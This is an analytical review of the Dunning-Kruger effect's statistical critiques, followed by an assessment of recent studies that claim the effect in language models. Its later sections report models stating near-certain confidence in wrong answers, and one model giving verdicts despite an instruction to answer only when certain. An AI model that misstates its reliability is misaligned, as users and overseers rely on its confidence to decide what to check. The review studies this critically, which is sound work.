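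Kruger and Dunning asked for estimates after the test, when students may know something about how lucky they were, such as whether the questions suited what they had revised. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, show that this probably reduces the bias. Some bias remains because a student who guessed usually still doesn't know whether she guessed right.

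### Optimism and the ends of the scale

Kruger and Dunning foresaw the objection about regression to the mean and answered that regression should produce errors of similar size among the lowest and highest scorers. In their data, the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, explained this difference by adding the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above average. (Krueger and Kruger are different psychologists.) If all students put themselves at the 66th percentile, the average self-rating of ability on the humour and logic tests, those at the 12th percentile would overrate themselves by 54 points and those at the 88th would underrate themselves by only 22, even though no student had more insight than another. In their own replication, Krueger and Mueller found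 that the difference between the two ends disappeared when they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect.

If general optimism makes low scorers' errors in judging themselves larger, general pessimism should make high scorers' errors larger. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, happened to observe both results in the same 151 students and alumni, who solved puzzles by choosing the missing piece of a pattern. Participants ranked themselves at the 58th percentile on average, and low scorers had the larger errors. But they underestimated their scores, guessing 62 on average when they had earned 78 on a scale from chance to perfection, and on these estimates high scorers had the larger errors.

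Burson, Larrick and Klayman had obtained a similar reversal in 2006 by making tasks seem hard, so that people of all skill levels ranked themselves low. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues replied in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008) that the Cornell tests were not easy either, with average scores between 49% and 66% on two of them. But Burson and colleagues' explanation depends on how hard a test seems. Students scored an average of 4.9 out of ten on the card problems and thought they had scored 6.6, so the problems may have seemed easier than they were.

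The limits of the scale also push errors toward the middle. A student who usually gets 97 out of 100 can underestimate her grade by 20 points but overestimate it by only three, while a student who scores near zero has far more room to overestimate. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that their weakest students could hardly have underestimated themselves. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue that these limits are enough to explain the effect without a psychological cause.

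Magnus and Peresetsky used data from 665 economics students in Moscow who took a statistics exam. After the first half, the students predicted their grade for the whole exam on a scale from 0 to 100, and a prediction within three points of the grade earned a bonus point. Magnus and Peresetsky shifted each year's predictions so that their average matched that year's average grade. In their model, a prediction equals the grade plus random noise, with any value outside the scale moved back inside it.

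Magnus and Peresetsky report a near-perfect fit between their model and the data, but it requires far more noise than the predictions contain. The differences between predicted and actual grades had a standard deviation of about 13 points. When they estimated the noise by maximum likelihood, which uses every individual prediction, they got 12.7 points, and the resulting curve departed from the data at high grades. The curve that matched the data needed 29.6 points of noise.

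That difference changes how much the scale limits matter. For a student with a grade of 70, the limits lower the expected prediction by about a quarter of a point under the maximum-likelihood settings and by about six points under the settings of the better-fitting curve. Scale limits must affect students who get almost everything right or wrong, but in this course the average grade was 40 and only 14% of grades were above 60, so the limits can't be the main reason these students' predictions followed their grades so weakly.

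### Correcting for luck

To separate luck from ability, Krueger and Mueller used one test to measure skill and another to calculate the gap, so that the same luck no longer affected both. Feld and colleagues point out that this creates the opposite problem, because luck on the first test now makes any real relationship look weaker. In the notation above, the slope becomes (c − 1)R. The correlation between repeated tests was only .56 for Krueger and Mueller's easy test and .17 for their difficult one. A true slope of −0.60 would have appeared as about −0.34 on the easy test and −0.10 on the difficult one, so their failure to find the effect is weak evidence against it.

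McIntosh and colleagues used the same approach with a more reliable measure. Participants first solved 48 puzzles to measure their skill, then solved 90 others and judged their own performance on them. Performance on the two sets correlated at .75. Less skilled participants still overestimated themselves more. Skill correlated with the gap between estimated and actual performance at −.57 for percentile ranks and −.43 for scores.

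Ehrlinger and colleagues instead used a single test and divided the slope of self-estimates on scores by the test's reliability, which turns cR back into c. This correction is valid under the model's assumptions. Feld and colleagues object that dividing the slope of the gap score would make the bias worse, which is true, but Ehrlinger and colleagues describe dividing the slope of the self-estimates.

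Ehrlinger and colleagues misapplied the result of their correction for unreliability. In one study, 124 psychology students estimated their scores on a 40-point exam. As the reliability, they used the correlation between scores on this exam and the next, which was .50. They report that the correction reduced the bottom quarter's overestimation only from 8.4 points to 7.2. But the 7.2 applies to a student whose ability is as low as those students' scores, and many of them had also been unlucky. They averaged 22.2 points in a class that averaged 28.5, so with a reliability of .50, their average ability would be about 25.4.

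These students thought they had scored 30.4, so they overestimated their ability by about five points, compared with 3.5 for the class as a whole. The bottom quarter was thus about 1.5 points more overconfident than the class average, whereas the uncorrected scores suggest a gap of nearly five. The true gap may be somewhat larger than 1.5 points, since the two exams came five weeks apart and a student's ability can change between them.

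Luck matters less in a study of college debaters by the same researchers. Judges scored 104 debaters over six rounds with a reliability of .85, and 58 debaters estimated their scores often enough to be included. Nearly all scores fell between 22 and 27. The bottom quarter averaged 23.8 and expected 24.9, while the top quarter averaged 26.4 and expected 26.5. Because the scores were this reliable, most of the difference between the two groups' overestimates must be real.

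Feld and colleagues used a method from economics called an instrumental variable, which uses only the part of the exam score that another measure of the same skill can predict. The estimate is the covariance between the gap and the second measure, divided by the covariance between the two measures. If luck on one measure is unrelated to luck on the other, luck cancels out and the result is c − 1.

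Their participants were economics students in Maastricht who predicted their exam grade, from 0 to 10, four weeks before the exam. Students whose predictions were within a quarter of a point entered a draw for a €20 voucher. The second measure was each student's average first-year grade, and the most recent grade in that average was at least eight months old. For the 67 students with complete data, the ordinary slope of the gap on the exam grade was −0.77 and the corrected slope was −0.60. The difference was statistically significant, so luck explained part of the effect but not all of it.

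With these coefficients, a student at the 10th percentile of skill overestimates her grade by about 1.8 points, and one at the 90th underestimates it by 0.2. (Feld and colleagues print 1.41 for the first figure, which doesn't follow from their own estimates.)

A slope of −0.60 means that c is 0.40, so a student who is better by one grade point expects a grade only 0.4 points higher. People with little information about their ability should guess close to the average, but these students could look at their first-year grades. For each additional point of first-year average, exam grades rose by 0.86 points, while predictions rose by an implied 0.34 points. The students gave their own record too little weight, which is an error of self-assessment, but the calculation gives no evidence that weak students made this error more than strong ones.

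In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza (2026) conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect is reversed. They reanalysed large replication datasets with a model that allows for randomness in both test scores and predictions. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they found that overconfidence is universal but that the most able people tend to be the most overconfident.

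In the notation used here, this requires c to be above 1, so that self-estimates rise faster than ability. Purely random noise in the predictions does not bias the slope, so the reversal must come from the correction for luck in the scores or from further assumptions about the predictions. Whether the reversal is plausible depends on the data. In Maastricht, the standard deviation was 0.86 for predictions and 2.01 for grades, so c could exceed 1 only if the exam's reliability were below about 0.18. In two large online replications of the Cornell studies, self-estimates varied more than scores did, so a reversal is at least possible there.

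Dawson and de Meza also offer an evolutionary reason to expect the reversal. Overconfidence leads to bad decisions, but these harm able people less, and able people gain more from being seen as able. Confidence can then be a credible signal of ability. The theory would explain a reversal, but doesn't show whether the correction that produced this one is right.

### Whether low scorers have poorer insight

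A gap score compares one overall estimate with one overall result, so it can't show how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones. Kruger and Dunning therefore also measured this more directly. When students graded five classmates' grammar tests, their grades correlated with the real scores at an average of .66 for the top quarter of students and .37 for the bottom quarter. Regression in the students' estimates of their own scores can't explain this difference, because they were judging other people's work.

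In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two tests that use self-estimates without subtracting the score. One fits a line to self-estimates plotted against measured ability and checks whether the points scatter more widely at the low end, as they might if less able people were worse at judging themselves. The other checks whether the line bends, because it would be flatter at the low end if less able people's self-estimates followed their ability less closely. In a community sample, Gignac and Zajenkowski found about equal scatter across the range of measured intelligence, and much less evidence for the effect than the original studies had suggested.

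Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, attributes the equal scatter to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted people's comparative self-ratings into IQ points. They used equal steps, but IQ follows a bell curve, so moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds about four IQ points, while moving from the 85th to the 95th adds about nine. Equal steps therefore misrepresent the distances between extreme self-ratings, and a test of scatter depends on those distances.

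Equal scatter would be limited evidence in any case, because scatter measures only how much self-estimates differ among people of the same ability. If all low scorers overrated themselves by 20 points, their estimates would all be wrong but would show no scatter.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, looked for the bend with much more data. They repeated the grammar and logic tests online with about 3,500 people each and compared two models of how people estimate their score. In both, people start with an expectation about their ability and update it according to which answers they believe they got right. One model gives everybody the same chance of misjudging whether an answer was right, while the other has that chance fall as the score rises.

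Even the model that assumes low and high scorers have equal insight into their own performance predicts that low scorers will overestimate themselves, because people with imperfect evidence rationally keep their estimates close to what they initially expected. The two models' predictions differ mainly for very high and very low scores, so the original studies, which divided a few dozen students into quarters, could not distinguish between the models.

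The model with unequal insight fitted better on both tests. On grammar, the estimated chance of misjudging an answer fell from 45% for someone with no right answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. On logic, it fell from 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 35%. The statistical evidence for this model is strong. Its Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure that penalises extra complexity, was better by 29 points on grammar and 49 on logic. But allowing insight to vary improved the fit by only a tiny amount, reducing the squared error by 1.0% on grammar and 1.6% on logic.

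Jansen and colleagues also used the test score as their measure of ability. On a 20-question test with five options per question, someone who only guesses gets four right on average, so differences among the lowest scores are mostly luck. Self-estimates should level off among those scores even if insight does not. The model includes guessing in how people judge themselves, but this doesn't show whether a given score came from luck or ability.

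To measure insight, McIntosh and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after each of the 90 test puzzles, then calculated how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. People who were worse at the puzzles also tended to be worse at judging which of their answers were right, and the correlation between the two abilities was .66.

This is good evidence that low scorers have poorer insight, but perhaps only because someone who can't work out the answer usually can't tell whether her guess was correct either. McIntosh and colleagues therefore also calculated metacognitive efficiency, which compares a person's discrimination with the best that their performance on the puzzles would allow. Efficiency had no clear relation to performance (the correlation was −.13). Less skilled people had less information to judge themselves by, but they used it about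 as well as anyone else. They were also less confident than skilled people, contrary to the popular picture of incompetent people as arrogant.

### Whether poor insight causes the gap

The best evidence for a causal link is an experiment in the original paper. After the card problems, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of the students ten minutes of training in how to solve them and the other half an unrelated task. All the students then reviewed their own tests, marked which answers they thought were right and estimated their scores again. In the bottom quarter, trained students lowered their average estimate from 5.3 right answers to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

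Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the training came after the test and left the scores unchanged. The training also didn't simply make students more modest, since those in the top quarter raised their estimates. The experiment shows that people can miss their mistakes because they don't know how to solve the problem, and that they notice them once they learn how.

Kruger and Dunning also tried to show that insight accounted for the differences between students. They counted how many of the ten answers each student correctly marked as right or wrong, and found that students with low counts overestimated themselves more, even among students with equal scores. For the weakest students, however, this count is almost the same measurement as their estimate of their own score. A student who got every answer wrong but thinks six are right has correctly identified four mistakes, so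 her count and her estimate must add up to ten. The average count and estimate were 3.5 and 6.3 in the untrained bottom quarter, and 9.3 and 1.0 in the trained one. A correlation between overestimation and this measure of insight is therefore close to inevitable.

McIntosh and colleagues avoided that overlap by measuring insight from the confidence ratings and calculating the gap from a separate overall estimate. For percentile ranks, they then split the relation between skill and the gap into a part that ran through performance (−0.68) and a part that ran through insight (+0.14). Among people who performed equally well, those with better insight tended to give slightly higher estimates, so poor insight did not inflate the low scorers' gaps.

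The large contribution of performance is less informative, because the gap is calculated partly from performance. It means only that the low scorers' estimates didn't fall as far as their scores. The small positive figure for insight is the evidence against the dual burden, but it comes from one type of puzzle with two possible answers.

*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022), a reply to critics, cites the studies by Feld and Jansen and their colleagues as support, and adds studies that Dunning believes avoid regression altogether. In one, 36 of 95 medical students failed a test of resuscitation skills, and only three of the 36 realised they had failed.

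A pass-fail result has the same problem. Suppose that 8% of students believe they have failed, whatever their result. About three of the 36 who failed would then recognise it, and 54 of the 59 who passed would correctly believe they had passed. The weak students would seem to have less insight than the strong ones, even though the self-judgments contained no information. To show a difference in insight, one also needs to know how many of the students who passed thought they had failed. The students' judgments after watching a video of their performance are more revealing, because 17 of the 36 who failed then recognised that they had. Many of them could evidently judge a poor performance when they saw it, which is hard to reconcile with a strict dual burden, but the other 19 still did not recognise that they had failed.

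Dunning also argues that the misjudgments are real whatever their cause. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology rotation, those who earned a D+ or lower had expected a B− on average. These students were wrong about their grades, but not necessarily as wrong about their ability, because some had bad luck and will score higher next time without learning anything more.

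The two sides come closest to agreeing about misconceptions. Dunning reports that the effect is strongest when people follow a mistaken rule. When asked what £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people add £5 a year and confidently answer £200, but the right answer is £265. Others have no rule to apply and know they are guessing. McIntosh and colleagues accept that people who systematically apply a wrong rule can be both incompetent and confident, but regard such cases as exceptions. The card problems may have been such a case, since the bottom quarter of participants solved almost none but believed they had solved more than half.

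Misconceptions can lead people who know less to rate their knowledge higher. In a survey of 1,300 Americans that Dunning describes, about a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism, and this group knew the least. Regression to the mean can't produce this result, because if self-ratings were random, people who rated themselves highly would have average knowledge.

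## Comparisons between models: claims of a Dunning-Kruger effect in AI

David Dunning thinks chatbots show the effect he and Kruger described, because with some exceptions they don't hold back when uncertain. He mentions a game in which people make up a phrase and ask a chatbot what it means, and the chatbot supplies a meaning when it should say it doesn't know the phrase. This shows that chatbots can be overconfident, but researchers have to compare chatbots with one another to find out whether the least able ones overrate themselves the most. In 2025 and 2026, four groups compared models with one another or with people, and all four reported something like the effect.

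### Confidence that barely varies

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, 24,000 trials in all. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects and ARC covers science. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in TriviaQA, it answers factual questions in its own words. With each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

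| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Calibration error | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 | 18.5 | .011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 | 12.2 | .140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 | 27.2 | .175 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 | 72.6 | .104 |

Ghosh and Panday calculated the calibration error by sorting each model's answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the distance between confidence and accuracy within the bands. If a model is overconfident in nearly every band, this average is almost the same as the overall gap between its confidence and accuracy. The two columns therefore count as one piece of evidence.

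Ghosh and Panday conclude that the least accurate model was the most overconfident and that better models were progressively better calibrated. The second claim is wrong, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than Claude Haiku 4.5 but worse calibrated. The first is correct, but it follows almost entirely from measuring overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across the four models, mean confidence falls by only 0.02 points for each additional point of accuracy, so the gap between them shrinks by about 1.02 points. When models report roughly the same confidence, the least accurate one has the largest gap.

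Luck explains part of this pattern in people but almost none of it in these models. The models each answered 6,000 questions, so the reliability of their scores is above 0.999. In the notation of the previous section, R is almost 1 and c, the change in self-estimates for each point of ability, is about −0.02. The models resemble the Cornell students on the logic test, whose estimates were about the same whether they had done well or badly.

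The limits of the scale matter more than luck. A model with 80.9% accuracy can overestimate itself by at most 19.1 points, while one with 23.3% accuracy can do so by up to 76.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap is 97% of its possible maximum and Kimi K2's is 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap is therefore smaller because its higher accuracy left less room for overestimation, and its confidence was hardly more restrained.

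A large gap also doesn't show that Kimi K2's confidence was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its confidence correlated with correctness at .104, compared with .011 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were also higher for Kimi K2, at .163 compared with .090. All of these correlations are weak, but they count against the idea that the weakest model was the worst at making this distinction.

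There are also reasons to doubt the data. Kimi K2 got only 6.6% of the 1,500 HellaSwag questions right, although each offers four choices and random guessing would give about 25%. A score this far below chance probably means that many of its replies were blank, cut off or in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. Its 3.9% on TriviaQA, where the other three models scored between 46% and 60%, may have the same cause. If so, the 72-point gap partly measures a failure to record answers, and the comparison of correlations is unreliable too.

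Two of the standard deviations that Ghosh and Panday report are impossible. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings vary most when all of them are either 0 or 100. Claude Haiku 4.5's mean rating was 86.0, so its standard deviation could be at most 34.7, but the reported figure is 41.0. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the maximum is 7.1 and the reported figure is 16.1. Perhaps the program that extracted the ratings sometimes picked up a number that was not a confidence rating. Ghosh and Panday cite the 41.0 as a sign that Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, but its averages on the four benchmarks don't support this. Its confidence averaged 74% on HellaSwag, where it was right 83% of the time, and 88% on TriviaQA, where it was right 46% of the time.

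The flat line across models also appears in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). Sun and colleagues combined facts from Wikidata into 10,000 yes-or-no questions, so that models would have to reason and not just remember. Five models from OpenAI and Meta had accuracies between 35% and 73%. Four reported an average confidence of 94% or 95%, and Llama 3.1 reported 86%. The slope of confidence on accuracy is again about −0.02. Sun and colleagues also remark that the models' confidence in no way reflects the large differences in accuracy.

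Here too, the weakest model scored below chance. GPT-3.5 answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It must have made some systematic error, such as answering "no" too readily. Kimi K2 and GPT-3.5 each account for about 70% of the variation in accuracy in their studies, so the apparent relation between ability and overconfidence depends heavily on one unusual model in each study.

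Ghosh and Panday suggest that training may have rewarded Kimi K2 for sounding confident whether or not it was right, but they did not test this. If developers generally train models this way, strong and weak models will sound similarly confident, and the weak ones will have larger gaps between confidence and accuracy even if they have no less insight into their own ability.

### How many participants there are

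Ghosh and Panday's 24,000 trials come from only four models. If those models were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for c would run from about −0.7 to +0.7, which includes the 0.40 that Feld and colleagues found among economics students in Maastricht. Ghosh and Panday's data therefore can't show whether confidence follows ability less closely among models than among people. The very small p-values in their paper come from tests of other questions, such as whether these four models differ in accuracy.

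The models aren't a random sample either. Two of the four come from Google, and three of Sun and colleagues' five come from OpenAI. Models from one developer may share habits, such as how readily they express doubt. If such habits correlate at 0.5 between models from the same developer, nine models, three from each of three developers, would give an estimate of the average habit only about as precise as one from four or five unrelated models.

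Researchers sometimes get a larger sample by counting the same model several times. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 models answered medical questions, and those with higher accuracy tended to report lower confidence in their correct answers. The reported correlation is −.40 with a p-value of .001. With only 12 cases, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about .20. It takes about 60 cases to reach .001, so the researchers may have counted each model once for each field of medicine. But a model that reports high confidence in its answers about surgery probably does the same for psychiatry, so its results in the two fields are not independent evidence of how accuracy and confidence are related across models.

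*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. Singh and colleagues tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, from Python to rare ones such as Ceylon. Worried that six models were too few, they tried to create more participants in three ways: giving models different personas, sampling several replies at a setting that makes the output more random, and writing ten paraphrases of the prompt. They report that the effect appeared in every version and was strongest for the repeated samples.

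These variants are not new participants, just as a student who takes the same exam in ten moods is still one student, and her ten exams can't show whether weak students differ from strong ones. Repeated samples also bring back the problem of luck, which using thousands of questions had removed. Ten runs of one model with one prompt have the same ability, so their scores differ only by chance and R is zero. If the self-estimates don't vary with that chance, the slope of the gap on the score, cR − 1, is exactly −1, even if the model knows its own ability perfectly. A researcher who plotted these ten runs would therefore find a Dunning-Kruger pattern on average.

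That artifact can't explain the correlations in the paper, because Singh and colleagues did not calculate them from gap scores. They measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number between 0 and 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, it chose which of two questions it was more confident of answering. The researchers turned many of these choices into ratings using Elo, a system that rates chess players from their wins and losses, and a similar system called TrueSkill. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 for the model's lowest-rated question to 1 for its highest.

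Relative confidence can show which questions a model is more confident about, but its average can't show whether one model is more confident than another. A model that is nearly sure of every answer and a model that doubts all of them could make the same choices and get the same ratings. If the ratings averaged 0.5 for every model, a model with 80% accuracy would seem underconfident by 30 points and one with 30% accuracy would seem overconfident by 20. Singh and colleagues observe that better models may become underconfident on this measure, but the rescaling alone could produce that result.

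In their tables, Singh and colleagues define "overestimation" as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which leaves out accuracy. This difference has a positive rank correlation of .775 with performance. Taken literally, this means that better models and easier languages show more overestimation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this in the text, but in their abstract they claim that less competent models show the stronger bias. The sensible conclusion is that the difference doesn't measure the Dunning-Kruger effect in either direction. They use the same measure to report that training a model on a single programming language strengthens the effect, so that result has no clear meaning either.

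The row for models in one of these tables also appears to be a mistake. Its three correlations and three p-values are identical to those in the row for programming languages. The p-value for the rank correlation, 0.000000018, fits 37 cases, whereas six cases would give about .07. Six models without ties also can't produce a rank correlation of .775, because the nearest possible values are .771 and .829. The paper therefore contains no usable statistical test of whether weaker models are more overconfident. Microsoft's page for the paper lists no corrected version.

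In the remaining evidence, the graphs, two small models, Mistral and Phi-3, report much more confidence than their accuracy justifies, while GPT-4o's confidence is closer to its accuracy. The comparison between programming languages uses more cases. GPT-4o was more overconfident about COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than about Python or JavaScript. But this compares tasks within one model, and psychologists call that pattern the hard-easy effect rather than the Dunning-Kruger effect. It appears whenever confidence falls less steeply than accuracy as questions get harder. A model could show it strongly without being any worse at judging its own ability than a weaker or stronger model.

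Singh and colleagues also link overconfidence to the rarity of a language, citing rank correlations of .68 to .80 with three popularity rankings. But these correlations are with confidence rather than overconfidence, and the table doesn't show whether a high rank means a common language or a rare one. If it means a common one, the models were more confident about languages they had probably seen more often, as models with good self-knowledge would be.

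### Declining to answer as a measure of confidence

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) had nine models check 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged true or false. Annotators sorted each reply into "true", "false" or "other". The researchers considered models' ratings of their own confidence too unreliable, so instead of asking for them, they measured perceived ability by the share of claims that got a definite verdict, which they call the certainty rate. They measured actual ability by the model's accuracy on those claims alone.

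Small models gave verdicts on more claims than large ones but were less accurate. Llama-2 7B gave a verdict on up to 88% of the claims and was around 60% accurate, while GPT-4o was 89% accurate but gave a verdict on only about 40%. Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, with small models overestimating their ability and large ones underestimating theirs.

Two equally able models can produce the same pattern if they differ in how much risk of error they accept. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being right on 40 out of 100 claims and a 55% chance on the other 60, and both estimate these chances perfectly. The cautious model answers only when its chance of being right is at least 80%. It answers 40 claims and gets 36 right, an accuracy of 90%. The bold model answers all 100 and gets 36 + 33 = 69 right. On the researchers' graph, the bold model has a perceived ability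 of 100% and an actual ability of 69%, while the cautious model has 40% and 90%.

In this example, the two models would have equal accuracy on the 40 claims that both answered. Qazi and colleagues made the same comparison with real models, using the few hundred claims on which every model gave a verdict. The larger models were still more accurate, and they also scored higher on MMLU. So the larger models are better fact-checkers, and the difference isn't just a result of picking easier claims.

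This check improves the measure of actual ability but not the measure of perceived ability. The share of claims a model answers and its accuracy on those answers are percentages of different things, so they need not be equal. A model that can judge 35% of the claims correctly, answers exactly those and declines the rest would have a certainty rate of 35% and an accuracy of 100%. By the researchers' standard, it would underestimate itself by 65 points, even though it identified exactly which claims it could judge correctly.

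In another of their checks, the result follows from how the score is defined. The check replaces accuracy with "abstention-friendly accuracy", which counts every refusal as a success. This score equals 1 minus the product of the certainty rate and the error rate among answered claims. If two models have the same error rate, the one that answers more claims therefore scores lower, and a model that refuses every claim scores 100%.

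The certainty rate also depends on how the researchers put the question. In three versions they added a short question to the claim, in the claim's own language. In the fourth they told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and to reply in a fixed format. The table shows how many claims got a verdict, calculated from the researchers' sample sizes:

| | "Is this true?" | "Is this false?" | "Is this true or false?" | Fact-checker instructions |
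|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 64% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 50% | 61% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 44% | 42% | 38% |

When asked "Is this false?", Mistral-7B answered fewer claims than GPT-4o. With the fact-checker instructions, it answered two and a half times as many. A person's belief in their own ability would hardly jump from 40% to 98% because someone rephrased the question, so the share of claims a model answers must largely reflect how it responds to instructions.

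A reply could also be classed as "other" for reasons unrelated to doubt about the answer. The category includes verdicts such as "largely false", remarks that a claim is misleading, nonsensical replies, and explanations that a chatbot has no access to current information. Developers train models to make such remarks to different degrees. All three Llama-2 models answered more claims on average than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so part of the pattern may be due to a difference between Meta and OpenAI. That difference doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Llama-2 70B also answered fewer claims than the two smaller Llama-2 models.

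OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, doesn't fit the trend. Given only the fact-checker instructions, it answered 72% of the claims with an accuracy of 84%, while GPT-4o answered 38%. Qazi and colleagues treat it as a promising exception. One exception among nine models is a large share of the evidence, and it suggests that the caution of GPT-4 and GPT-4o came from how OpenAI trained them rather than from their ability.

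One result in the table does indicate a weakness in the smaller models. The fact-checker instructions were to answer "true" or "false" only when absolutely certain, but Mistral-7B gave a verdict on 98% of the claims. Either it could not tell which claims it was unsure about or it did not follow the instruction, and in both cases it would mislead a user who relied on it to hold back.

### A steeper line than people's

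Sun and colleagues use the name "Dunning-Kruger effect" for a pattern inside each model. They estimated how much accuracy changes for each point of confidence, which they call the confidence gradient. A well-calibrated model has a gradient of 1, because answers with 90% confidence are right ten points less often than answers with 100%. For comparison, they recruited people online to answer ten questions each from a set of 2,000, which the models also answered:

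| | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 68% | 81% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 94% | 96% |
| Standard deviation of confidence | 20.3 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence gradient | 0.52 | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| Estimated accuracy at 100% confidence | 81% | 84% | 92% |
| Share of variation in correctness explained | 5% | 9% | 8% |

In a study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o and people were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o overestimated its accuracy by 26 points, while people overestimated theirs by only four. The difference is clear, though the conditions were not quite the same. The researchers paid people under a scheme that rewarded honest confidence ratings, and had the models explain their reasoning before rating their confidence.

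Sun and colleagues' interpretation of the gradient is less convincing. At 100% confidence, GPT-4o's estimated accuracy is 84%, so it is overconfident by 16 points. At 90% confidence, its estimated accuracy is about 58%, so it is overconfident by 32 points. People, by contrast, become less overconfident as their confidence falls, and they are slightly underconfident at 50%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models lose track of the limits of their knowledge as they become less certain, and they call this a stark manifestation of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

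A steep gradient can just as well mean that a model uses too little of the scale. GPT-4o expresses within a few points the differences that people spread over half the scale, so a one-point drop in its confidence corresponds to a larger drop in accuracy. If a user read its "100%" as 84% and its "90%" as 58%, and adjusted the values in between accordingly, the overconfidence would disappear and the order of the answers from most to least certain would stay the same. On these questions, GPT-4o's confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better than people's did, explaining 9% of the variation in correctness compared with 5% for people (correlations of about .30 and .22).

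People's gradient of 0.52 is also too low for good calibration, since their confidence varies more than their accuracy. This may be partly because Sun and colleagues pooled the answers of hundreds of people but analysed each model separately. Suppose two people are both right 70% of the time, but one always reports 90% confidence and the other 50%. Pooling people who differ in this way adds variation in confidence but not in accuracy, which lowers the gradient even if each person's confidence follows their own accuracy well. A fairer comparison would look at how each person's confidence and accuracy vary around their own averages.

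By this definition, better models have a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect, as Sun and colleagues explicitly conclude. On the full set of questions, GPT-4o and o1 had gradients of 2.57 and 2.77, compared with 1.36 for the much less accurate GPT-3.5. Ghosh and Panday, as well as Qazi and colleagues, use the same name for the finding that worse models are more overconfident. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns a model's less certain answers and the second concerns its average overconfidence, but they can't both count as evidence for a single effect.

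### Confidence in wrong answers

Weak models often fail to lower their confidence, and this is true even if the objections to calling it a Dunning-Kruger effect are correct. In the clinical study, the six least accurate models reported an average confidence of 79.6% when they were right and 79.5% when they were wrong. A doctor could not tell from these ratings alone which answers to check. GPT-3.5 was right on 49% of the questions and reported 82% confidence, while GPT-4o was right on 74% and reported 63%.

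The stronger models were less overconfident on average, but only slightly better at reporting lower confidence when they were wrong. The six most accurate models averaged 72.5% confidence when right and 69.4% when wrong. The largest difference among the 12 models, Llama-3-70B's, was only about six points.

Accurate models were also highly confident in their wrong answers to nursing questions. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* tested four models or services on 237 questions, and they scored between 64% and 86%. Each gave a confidence score of 8 or more to between 88% and 94% of its wrong answers. Sider Fusion, the least accurate, had the lowest rate, at 88%. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the most accurate, made only 32 mistakes but was highly confident in 30 of them. The more accurate models were safer to use mainly because they made fewer mistakes.

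These results fit Dunning's remark that chatbots don't know when to hold back, but they don't show that a lack of skill is the reason. Singh and colleagues suggest that future work test this with a counterpart to Kruger and Dunning's training experiment. Researchers would train models in different ways and see whether performance and the ability to judge it always improve together.

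## Self-efficacy questionnaires given to models

So far, the models have mostly rated their confidence in particular answers, but researchers have also given them questionnaires about general self-efficacy. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) included the General Self-Efficacy Scale in a set of psychological tests for language models. The scale has ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort." Respondents rate each from 1 ("Not at all true") to 4 ("Exactly true"), so totals run from 10 to 40.

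### Ten models and ten statements

Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave the scale to ten models under four conditions. In one, the models had no task beforehand. In the others, they first answered three mathematics questions, answered three questions about social common sense, or summarised an interview, a news text and a medical note. They got no feedback on their work before rating themselves. These were their totals:

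| | No task | After mathematics | After social questions | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
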